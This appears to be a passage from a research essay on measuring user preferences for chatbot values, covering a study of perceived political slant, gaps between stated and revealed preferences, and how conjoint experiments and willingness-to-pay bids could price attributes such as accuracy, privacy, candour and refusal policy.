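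Westwood, Grimmer and Hall studied neutrality by showing Americans pairs of anonymous answers to political questions and asking which way each answer leaned. The study collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 topics (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford's Graduate School of Business.

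The researchers also instructed models to be neutral. People then saw less slant, especially if they were Republicans, and reported more satisfaction. This looks like a preference for neutrality, but for a Republican, a neutral answer is also closer to his own views than a left-leaning one. For a Democrat, neutrality moves the answer further away. Comparing the two parties would separate a taste for neutrality from a taste for congenial answers, meaning those that favour the user's own side:

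```
change in Republicans' satisfaction = taste for neutrality + taste for congenial answers
change in Democrats' satisfaction   = taste for neutrality − taste for congenial answers
```

If satisfaction rose by 0.5 points among Republicans and fell by 0.1 among Democrats, the taste for neutrality would be 0.2 and the taste for congenial answers 0.3. The calculation assumes that both parties have the same tastes and see the same slant in the original answers, and that the instruction changed only the slant. But a model told to be neutral may also write vaguer answers.

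Being satisfied with a chatbot's answer is also different from choosing to use that chatbot. People in the slant study saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini models as the most neutral. Yet in Zou's survey a year later, more than twice as many American users relied mainly on ChatGPT as on Gemini. ChatGPT's users may care about neutrality but less than about other things, or they may never have noticed a slant that the study's participants had been told to look for.

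A direct test would offer people left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral versions of one model and let them choose one for their own political questions. The slant study didn't include that choice. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people preferred a chatbot that agreed with them to neutral and challenging ones, but they were discussing personal problems. People may judge a chatbot by a different standard when they discuss an election.

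### Five causes of the gap

Suppose 80% of people say they want a neutral chatbot, but only 35% pick the neutral answer when it appears beside one they agree with. At least five things could cause this gap, and a different change to the study would affect each one.

| Possible cause | Change to the study | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People give answers that make them look good | Make it impossible to link an answer to a person | Fewer people say they want neutrality |
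| The answer costs nothing | Give people the chatbot they ask for | Fewer ask for neutrality, even in private |
| People can't see the value when they choose | Label each answer's slant | More people choose the neutral answer |
| Impulse overrides reflection | Have people choose in advance, with the same labels | More choose neutrality than on the spot |
| No available chatbot has the value | Add a neutral chatbot | Many people switch to it |

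Researchers often use a list experiment to find out whether people are adjusting their answers to look good. Half the participants see four unrelated statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "I would rather a chatbot shared my political views". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% agree with the added statement, although nobody has admitted to it individually. If only 12% agree when asked openly, the other 18% were hiding their view. Kirk and colleagues list pressure to give a respectable answer among the possible causes of the gap between stated preferences and choices in PRISM. It probably explains only part of the gap, because participants answered online and some openly demanded an uncensored chatbot or defended supposed hate speech.

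The data show more clearly that people could rate every attribute highly without giving anything up. Four of PRISM's seven attributes averaged above 80, and 33 of the people Chen and colleagues studied gave all seven the same score. Measuring importance relative to a person's other answers corrects for a general tendency to give high ratings, but it doesn't make anyone give up accuracy to get neutrality. A survey can require that trade-off by asking people to choose between hypothetical products with different strengths, or by making them actually use the chatbot they asked for.

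When users choose between chatbot answers, they can't always tell which one better fits their values. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Fact-checking labels might have changed those choices, but they wouldn't have helped another participant, who dismissed accurate answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. He may have sincerely wanted truthful answers and still rejected the accurate ones. These few cases show that such choices happen, but not how often.

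Kleinberg and colleagues modelled the conflict between impulse and reflection with two selves. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back two years later to compare models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred models trained on PRISM ratings to the original version, but the training had also made the models wordier, more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Only 43 of the 1,500 original participants had asked for a chatbot that seeks a relationship, and 15 had asked for one that doesn't. People may have rewarded these traits on impulse, or without noticing them. Impulse would be the better explanation if people who knew about the traits still chose such a model on the spot but rejected it when choosing for the following week.

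Finally, people can't choose a value that no model offers. If nearly all models lean the same way, even someone who cares deeply about neutrality will end up using a slanted one. Hall, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, raises the possibility that models could compete by offering different political views, which would give users more choice. The topic of a conversation can also limit which values affect a user's choices. Kirk and colleagues point out that a person who cares about safety may never discuss anything that raises a safety concern.

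Several causes may act together, so researchers would have to make the changes one at a time to separate their effects. In the example, private answers might lower the stated share from 80% to 72%, and real consequences might lower it further to 60%. Labels might raise the share choosing the neutral answer from 35% to 45%, and choosing in advance might raise it to 55%. The gap would then shrink from 45 points to 5, with changes in statements and choices each accounting for 20 points. Consequences also discourage posturing, so researchers who introduced them before privacy would attribute more of the change to the original statements having had no consequences. Randomly assigning people to different combinations of the changes would show how much the order matters.

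### Which preference should count

Even a full explanation of the gap would not settle whether developers should follow people's stated preferences or their choices. One argument for following choices is that they predict behaviour better. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents given information about a person's past choices involving risk with agents given the person's own statement of their preferences. The agents given past choices predicted the person's next choices better on average, and a few well-selected choices provided much of the benefit. But the experiment defined success as matching a later choice, so an agent that predicted perfectly would also reproduce any choices the person regretted.

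Following users' choices also keeps developers from assuming they know users' interests better than users do. This argument is strongest when people understand the options and bear the consequences themselves, as they usually do with the length of an answer, and weaker when they can't see what they are choosing.

Others would give more weight to considered judgments, which people reach with enough information and time to think. Kirk and colleagues warn that people's preferences may conflict with their own interests because they are short-sighted or lack information. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale would tell users about trade-offs, such as evidence that making a model warmer can make it less accurate, and ask them to set priorities. Most survey answers are much less considered than this. The typical PRISM participant spent 13 minutes on the whole survey, so an answer about neutrality may be as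 hasty as a vote. Someone also has to decide which facts and arguments people hear before they judge, and that decision can influence the result.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues found that participants were more positive about personalising a chatbot through explicit judgments and stated preferences than through inferences from chat history, demographics or psychological profiles. Explicit judgments include ratings of answers, so this finding supports letting people know that their preferences are being collected, but it doesn't favour surveys over votes.

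A third position is that neither stated preferences nor choices should decide how an AI system behaves. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences don't adequately represent human values. They propose holding an AI system to standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated. On this view, whether a general-purpose assistant should take sides in an election depends on what society can reasonably expect of it. A user's enjoyment of partisan answers wouldn't settle the question, because the election also affects other people.

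Preference data is still relevant to negotiation, since the people negotiating need to know what users want and what they will put up with. Someone also has to decide who takes part. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale see this as a political problem that calls for a fair and democratic process, because better measurement won't resolve people's moral disagreements about guardrails.

Because users disagree, a single model will behave in ways that many of them would not have chosen, whether its developer follows votes, considered judgments or a negotiated standard. In PRISM's representative American sample, even the model that people chose most often was the favourite in only 45% of the conversations where it appeared, usually against three others.

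## Estimating the weight of values with conjoint experiments

A conjoint experiment describes two or more products whose attributes vary at random and asks people which they would choose. This makes them give up one thing they value for another, whereas a person filling in a survey can call accuracy, safety and neutrality all very important. Health economists use the method to study treatments, often calling it a discrete choice experiment, and political scientists use it to study candidates. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) notes that it is not yet a default method in many groups that study how people use computers, which may be one reason so few researchers have applied it to a chatbot's values.

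### Designing the choices

The researcher first picks the attributes and gives each one a few levels. A study of chatbot values might show people a card like this invented one:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | 90% | 80% |
| When your plan has a weakness | Points it out unasked | Mentions it only if you ask |
| Violent scenes in fiction | Writes them | Declines to write them |
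| Monthly price | $20 | $10 |

The respondent chooses A, B or neither, then sees another pair. Most studies show each person between six and ten pairs.

Even a few attributes produce far more combinations than anyone could test. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), a study of which people the public thinks should receive a service, had 25,920 possible profiles. The researchers therefore generated each question at random. They first shuffled the order of the attributes, so that none carried extra weight from always being listed first, and then drew a level of each attribute for each of the two profiles.

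Other researchers choose a small set of profiles in advance so that the attributes are uncorrelated. In *Women’s Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women’s Health*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2025) reduced 3,200 possible chatbots to 25 this way. They then created the choices by pairing one of the 25 with each of the other 24.

The option to choose neither chatbot matters because people may prefer one of the two but still not want to use it. Without that option, an experiment can estimate which attributes people prefer but not how many people would use the chatbot.

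### How random profiles break up the bundle

Votes and market shares combine the effects of a company's values, capability, style and brand. Conjoint experiments separate these effects by showing people pairs of chatbot profiles with randomly assigned attributes, so a candid chatbot is as likely as any other to be the less capable of the two.

Take the earlier example of users who give capability a weight of 1.2 and candour a weight of −0.4. When the candid chatbot was always one unit more capable, it won 69% of the votes, and candour could have passed for an advantage. Now suppose that a conjoint experiment assigns high or low capability to each chatbot by the toss of a coin:

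| Capability of the candid chatbot compared with its rival | How often this happens | Share choosing the candid chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| One unit lower | 25% | 17% |
| The same | 50% | 40% |
| One unit higher | 25% | 69% |
| Average | | 42% |

The average is below half, so even a simple count now shows that these users dislike candour. The researcher doesn't need to know anything about companies, because the profiles don't belong to any.

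However, randomisation separates the effects of only the attributes shown on the card. If the card doesn't mention accuracy, people may assume that a candid chatbot is also more accurate and choose it for that reason. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) raises a similar question in a conjoint experiment on hiring systems, where applicants might want an explanation or an appeal for its own sake or only because it catches mistakes. Stating accuracy on every card reduces this problem, but people can always make assumptions about other attributes that the cards omit.

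### Two ways to analyse the choices

Conditional logit uses the same random utility model as before. The formula that turned appeal into market shares now gives the probability that a person picks each option on a card. The analyst looks for the weights that best predict people's choices.

Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, proposed a measure that doesn't require an assumption about the shape of the chance terms. The average marginal component effect is the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one level of an attribute replaces another. With fully random profiles, a comparison of two shares estimates it:

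```
effect of candour = share of candid profiles that people chose
                    − share of other profiles that people chose
```

In the example, half the candid profiles face another candid profile and win 50% of the time, while the other half face a profile that isn't candid and win 41.5%. People choose 45.75% of candid profiles and 54.25% of the rest, so the effect of candour is −8.5 percentage points. That number is easier to explain than a weight of −0.4, but it depends on how the other attributes varied. If the capability gaps on the cards were three times as large, more choices would depend on capability, and the effect of candour would shrink to −5.5 points even with users' tastes unchanged.

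### What an improvement is worth in money

If price is one of the attributes, the analyst can convert every other weight into money. Willingness to pay for a better level of an attribute is the price rise that would exactly cancel its appeal. In one such experiment, Wang and colleagues surveyed gynaecology patients at a hospital in Hebei, a province in northern China, between December 2022 and February 2023. The 957 women in the analysis chose one of two hypothetical chatbots for women's health, or neither.

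The coefficient for 100% accuracy, compared with 60%, was 0.940. Each extra yuan of the fee lowered a chatbot's score by 0.095. A fee increase of x yuan therefore cancels the gain in accuracy when 0.095x equals 0.940:

```
willingness to pay = 0.940 / 0.095 = 9.9 yuan
```

The fee levels ranged from 0 to 20 yuan a month, so this is 9.9 yuan, or about $1.40 at the paper's exchange rate.

| Change in the chatbot | Coefficient | Worth, in yuan a month | 95% interval |
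|---|---|---|---|
| Information very practical instead of very impractical | 1.085 | 11.5 | 8.7 to 14.2 |
| Accuracy of 100% instead of 60% | 0.940 | 9.9 | about 6.6 to 13.2 |
| Very easy to understand instead of harder to understand | 0.907 | 9.6 | 6.8 to 12.3 |
| Knowledge of diseases instead of gender knowledge | 0.751 | 7.9 | 5.0 to 10.9 |
| No collection of background information | 0.080 | 0.8 | −1.0 to 2.7 |

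The paper repeats the interval for legibility beside accuracy, apparently by mistake. The interval in the table is an approximation, calculated by dividing both ends of the coefficient's interval by 0.095.

Wang and colleagues also calculated each attribute's relative importance, meaning its largest coefficient as a share of the sum for all six attributes. Practical information ranked first at 28.1% and accuracy second at 24.4%, while the fee had 2.5% and the collection of background information 2.1%. The researchers concluded that cost was relatively unimportant, but this calculation understates its importance. The fee's coefficient is the effect of a single yuan, while accuracy's is the effect of moving from the worst level to the best. Over its full range of 20 yuan, the fee changes a chatbot's score by 1.9, more than any other attribute does.

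| Attribute | Importance, counting one yuan of the fee | Importance, counting all 20 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Practical information | 28.1% | 19.2% |
| Accuracy | 24.4% | 16.6% |
| Legibility | 23.5% | 16.0% |
| Type of content | 19.5% | 13.3% |
| Monthly fee | 2.5% | 33.6% |
| Background information | 2.1% | 1.4% |

The willingness-to-pay figures don't have this problem, because they correctly use the effect of one yuan as an exchange rate.

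### Do people care about privacy?

The attribute in the Hebei study that comes closest to a value is whether the chatbot collects personal information, and it had no significant effect. The interval rules out an average value of more than about 2.7 yuan, or 38 US cents, a month. These women may still have cared about privacy. The card asked whether to allow "the collection of background information (only question and answer information)", which some may have read as a promise that the chatbot would keep only their questions and its answers. They were also patients in a hospital, where giving one's background is part of getting good advice. Some may have preferred a chatbot that knew their history while others wanted it to know nothing, and these preferences would have cancelled out in the average.

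American users put a much higher price on privacy when Zou described more specific practices. The survey she used to measure market shares in June 2026 also contained a conjoint experiment. Each respondent saw six pairs of hypothetical subscription plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans varied in price, in whether people reviewed users' conversations, in whether the company trained its model on those conversations, and in whether answers contained sponsored content.

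| Feature of the plan | Worth, a month | Change in the probability of choosing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | +11.6 points |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | +6.7 points |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | +3.1 points |

A study with a single "privacy" attribute would have missed the difference between $11.20 and $2.97. Sponsored answers arguably also concern candour, since the user has to wonder whose interests a recommendation serves.

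Zou tied each choice to one of the respondent's own uses of AI. Avoiding human review was worth $9.45 for tasks that respondents did not consider sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, while the value of avoiding sponsored answers hardly changed. This is some evidence that people were thinking about what they would actually type. The dollar amounts are less believable. Three of the four attributes were about data and advertising, and none was about how good the answers were, so the choices drew attention to privacy, and respondents never had to give up better answers for it. Zou also left out the choices of "neither", so the estimates describe trade-offs only among people willing to take some plan. She treats the amounts as relative valuations, not prices that people would pay in a market.

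The same respondents' behaviour gives another reason for caution. Over 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Ignorance may partly explain this, since about 60% didn't know whether their assistant was trained on what they wrote. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also reports a gap between concern and behaviour among 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as at least sensitive.

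### The purpose, the provider and the manner

Three other conjoint studies vary what a chatbot is for, who provides it and how it communicates. *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) surveyed 1,989 Americans about AI for administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Purpose affected demand most, with practical uses the most popular and romance the least. Privacy and personalisation also affected demand, but the mode of interaction did not. Making the product free raised interest sharply, though less for friendship and romance.

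Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered an experiment on whether Americans would use an AI assistant from a public institution. They planned to recruit about 5,000 adults and give each ten choices. Half would choose among private assistants or choose no assistant, and the other half would also see a public one. The assistants would vary in type of provider, performance, conditions of access and monthly fee. Fieldwork was due to run from January to April 2026, but they do not appear to have published results.

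Comparing the two halves would show what a public assistant's users would choose without it. Suppose 60% choose a private assistant when there is no public one, and 50% do when there is. If the public assistant gets 20% of the choices, half its users would otherwise have chosen a private assistant and half would have used nothing.

However, the type of provider can mean different things to different people. Some may expect a public assistant to be more neutral or to protect their data, while others may expect it to spy on them or favour the government. The card states performance and price, so people don't have to guess them, but their guesses about neutrality would still affect the estimate. Lee and Yang planned to ask about trust in institutions and attitudes to privacy, which could help explain why people choose or avoid the public option.

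Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr (2026), in *Patient-centered communication preferences in AI-powered mental health chatbots*, studied how people want a chatbot to behave when they ask for mental health advice. They first asked 414 Americans which of 24 features of a consultation mattered most and least, and kept the two highest-ranked features from each of three groups. Another 268 people then chose between two chatbots eight times. Each chatbot had a high or low level of each of the six features. Price was not included, and participants had to choose one of the two chatbots.

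| Higher level | Lower level | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective listening | No reference to what the user said | 1.26 |
| Evaluates several symptoms | Basic screening | 1.25 |
| Direct contact with a health community | No support contacts | 1.09 |
| Continuing support | One conversation | 0.87 |
| Detailed explanation of medicine | Brief overview | 0.83 |
| Wide scope of help | Narrow scope | 0.62 |

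Reflective listening, in which the chatbot restates the user's concerns in its own words before giving advice, had a weight of 1.26, about twice that of a wider scope of help. This preference resembles the wish to feel understood that Ibrahim and colleagues found among people who chose a flattering chatbot. But a chatbot can listen reflectively and still disagree with the user, so the weight does not measure how much users like flattery.

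### The values that conjoint studies leave out

Literature searches found no conjoint study that varies a chatbot's political slant, how often it refuses requests, how candid it is or which country its developer comes from. The other health chatbot studies that Angermayr and colleagues review concern features such as practical information, video, security and a choice of languages. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) comes closer, with a discrete choice experiment on which ethical principles people want AI systems to follow. But a preference for a principle doesn't fully show what conduct people want, because two chatbots that both claim to be fair can treat the same political question very differently.

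The slant study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall at least used real chatbot answers. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), Republicans reported modestly more interest in using the models that the researchers had told to be neutral. But the study didn't vary price or capability alongside slant, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy or money a Republican would give up for a neutral chatbot.

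This gap is surprising, because a conjoint card can describe a chatbot's refusal policy as easily as its fee. Because of the gap, nobody has a conjoint estimate of the weights that can't be identified from votes and market shares.

### Choosing words and levels

A first attempt to fill the gap could easily go wrong by describing chatbots with labels such as "honest" and "unbiased". Almost nobody wants a dishonest chatbot, so the experiment would find a large positive weight for honesty but reveal little about how people react when a chatbot tells them they are wrong. The mental-health study has a mild form of this problem, because people preferred the higher level of all six features. Higher levels mostly offered more of something good, and their only drawback was that another feature might be worse.

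Better levels describe what the chatbot does, including the part that some people will dislike:

| Label that few would oppose | Two levels that people could reasonably disagree about |
|---|---|
| Honest | Points out weaknesses in your plan unasked / mentions them only if you ask |
| Responsible | Declines to write graphic violence in fiction / writes it |
| Unbiased | Sets out both parties' tax plans without a verdict / says which plan it thinks is better |
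| Safe | Sends you to a doctor before discussing a dose / gives the usual dose with a warning |

Even with these descriptions, people have to imagine much of what the answers would be like. Showing two sample answers for each level would help them understand what they were choosing, but it would also bring back differences in style.

The estimates also depend on how far apart the levels are. In the Hebei study, raising accuracy from 60% to 100% was worth 9.9 yuan a month. The step from 60% to 70% accounted for 5.9 yuan of that, and the step from 90% to 100% for 3.2 yuan. The women valued 80% accuracy slightly less than 70%, though the difference could be due to chance. If the least accurate chatbot in the study had been right 90% of the time, the same women would have seemed to value accuracy at 3.2 yuan, and its share of importance would have fallen from 17% to 6% (counting the full range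 of the fee).

For values, the levels should therefore match the differences between available chatbots. If one chatbot refuses 2% of a typical user's requests and its rival refuses 4%, an experiment comparing "never refuses" with "often refuses" would greatly exaggerate how much that difference affects people's choice between them.

### Hypothetical choices

Participants in these experiments didn't have to use or pay for the chatbot they picked. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* argues that discrete choice experiments are more reliable than other ways of asking about preferences because they resemble a choice between real products. They do make people face trade-offs, but a hypothetical $20 price doesn't feel like spending $20. If people pay too little attention to price, the price coefficient is too small and every estimate of monetary value is too high. For example, if the fee coefficient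 in Hebei had been twice as large, full accuracy would have been worth 5 yuan instead of 10. The ratios between the other weights would stay the same, so they are safer to use.

Inattentive respondents are also a problem. Angermayr and colleagues recruited 1,440 people for a larger survey in which each person evaluated an AI chatbot, an online community or one of two kinds of clinician. They excluded 387 people who couldn't correctly say which one they had been asked about.

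Conjoint experiments don't entirely remove the pressure to give a respectable answer. Ash and colleagues found that people thought others were more interested in AI companions than they said they were themselves, and the difference was largest for the purposes that people rated lowest. They interpret this as stigma leading people to understate their own interest. A conjoint experiment on refusals could have the same problem, since someone who wants a chatbot to write sexual fiction may not choose that option in a survey.

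### Whose preference is the average?

An average marginal component effect combines how many people prefer an attribute with how strongly they prefer it, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) objected that political scientists often took a positive effect to mean that most voters prefer the attribute.

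In an invented example, 100 users choose between two chatbots shown on a card. Each chatbot is randomly described as either neutral or on the user's side politically, and as having either high or low capability. Sixty users choose the more capable chatbot, and prefer the neutral one only when capability is equal. The other forty choose the chatbot on their side, and consider capability only when the two have the same politics. If the chatbots are identical, all users choose at random.

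| Group | How often they choose a neutral profile | How often they choose a partisan profile | Effect of neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 users who put capability first | 62.5% | 37.5% | +25 points |
| 40 users who put their own side first | 25% | 75% | −50 points |
| All 100 | 47.5% | 52.5% | −5 points |

The average effect of neutrality is negative, although 60% of users would choose the neutral chatbot over an equally capable partisan one.

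In reply, Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2023), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, defended the average as the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected vote share. Voters choose between whole candidates, who differ in many ways at once, so this number is useful to a candidate deciding on a position, and likewise to a company. In the example, a developer that made its chatbot neutral would lose 5 points of market share on average, if its rivals resembled the random profiles. This is because the majority would act on their preference for neutrality only when the two chatbots were equally capable, while the minority would always choose the partisan chatbot over a neutral one.

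The two sides are largely answering different questions, and researchers studying values should say which one they are asking. Market share is the right measure for predicting what companies will gain by selling. A public body that wants to know whether most citizens would prefer neutral chatbots needs the 60% figure, which can't be calculated from the average effect. Researchers can get closer to that figure by comparing neutral and partisan profiles that are otherwise identical, or by letting weights differ between people. Angermayr and colleagues let weights differ by using a mixed logit model, which estimates both the average of each weight and how widely it varies.

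### Real chatbots and real money

A stronger experiment would replace the cards with working chatbots. Researchers could use instructions or further training to make eight versions of one model, covering every combination of two levels of candour, two refusal policies and two ways of handling political questions. Each participant would use several versions for their own tasks, in random order, and then make a choice that cost money.

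Before anyone used the eight versions, the researchers would have to check that they differed only as intended. They could give them all the same capability tests, compare the length, formatting and tone of their answers, and ask people who didn't know which version was which whether they could see the difference in values. If the candid versions wrote longer answers, the researchers could shorten those answers and test again. They couldn't remove every difference, because a refusal leaves the task undone and an answer that criticises a plan will praise it less.

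For the paid choice, the researchers could borrow a procedure from *PRISM-X*. After each of four conversations with different models, Kirk and colleagues asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The team told participants it would pick one of the models at random and compare the bid for that model with the team's cost of providing the service. Anyone who had bid at least that much would get the subscription at cost, and the others would get nothing.

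Under this rule, a person does best to bid exactly what the subscription is worth to him, because his bid decides only whether he buys, not what he pays. Suppose a week's use is worth £3 to him. If the price is £2, a bid of £3 gets him the subscription for £2, while a bid of £1 gets him nothing. If the price is £4, a bid of £5 makes him pay £4 for something worth £3 to him. Kirk and colleagues used questions about two imaginary bidders to test whether participants understood this.

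With values assigned at random, a regression of the bids would put a price on each one directly:

```
bid = the person's usual bid
      + v1 × (1 if candid) + v2 × (1 if it refuses more) + v3 × (1 if politically neutral)
      + order of use + chance
```

If v1 were −0.40, candour would lower what an average person would pay by 40p a week. Because good chatbots are available for free, many people might bid nothing for any version, which would hide their preferences between versions. The researchers could instead give everyone a month's subscription and ask how much of a £10 bonus they would give up to have one version instead of another. If the answers had a standard deviation of £2, about 800 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 20p. Studying rare behaviour would require more participants, or ones who often make the requests that the policies treat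 differently.

Researchers have already tried most of the parts separately:

| Part of the design | Who has tried it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Random differences in a value, with the same instructions on tone and formatting | Ibrahim and colleagues, for flattery | Money, and more than a few messages |
| Ways of refusing, balanced across kinds of request | Zheng and colleagues | The participants' own motives, and money |
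| Weeks of use | Kirk and colleagues, for warmth | A choice of whether to come back or pay |
| A choice that researchers carry out for some participants | Conlon and Schwardmann | A price, and a known alternative |
| A bid that can lead to a purchase | Kirk and colleagues, in *PRISM-X* | Models that differed only in their values |

Zheng and colleagues' design would be especially useful for studying refusals. Each participant encountered four chatbots, one for each of four kinds of risky request: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy violations. The researchers rotated the ways of refusing so that, across participants, each appeared equally often with every kind of request and in every position. A way of refusing therefore couldn't do well just because it came first or was paired with the mildest request.

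No published study appears to combine these parts. The easiest way to start would probably be to add the *PRISM-X* bids to the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, whose flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots all ran on the same model. The difference between the bids for the flattering and challenging versions would show how much people will pay to have a chatbot agree with them.
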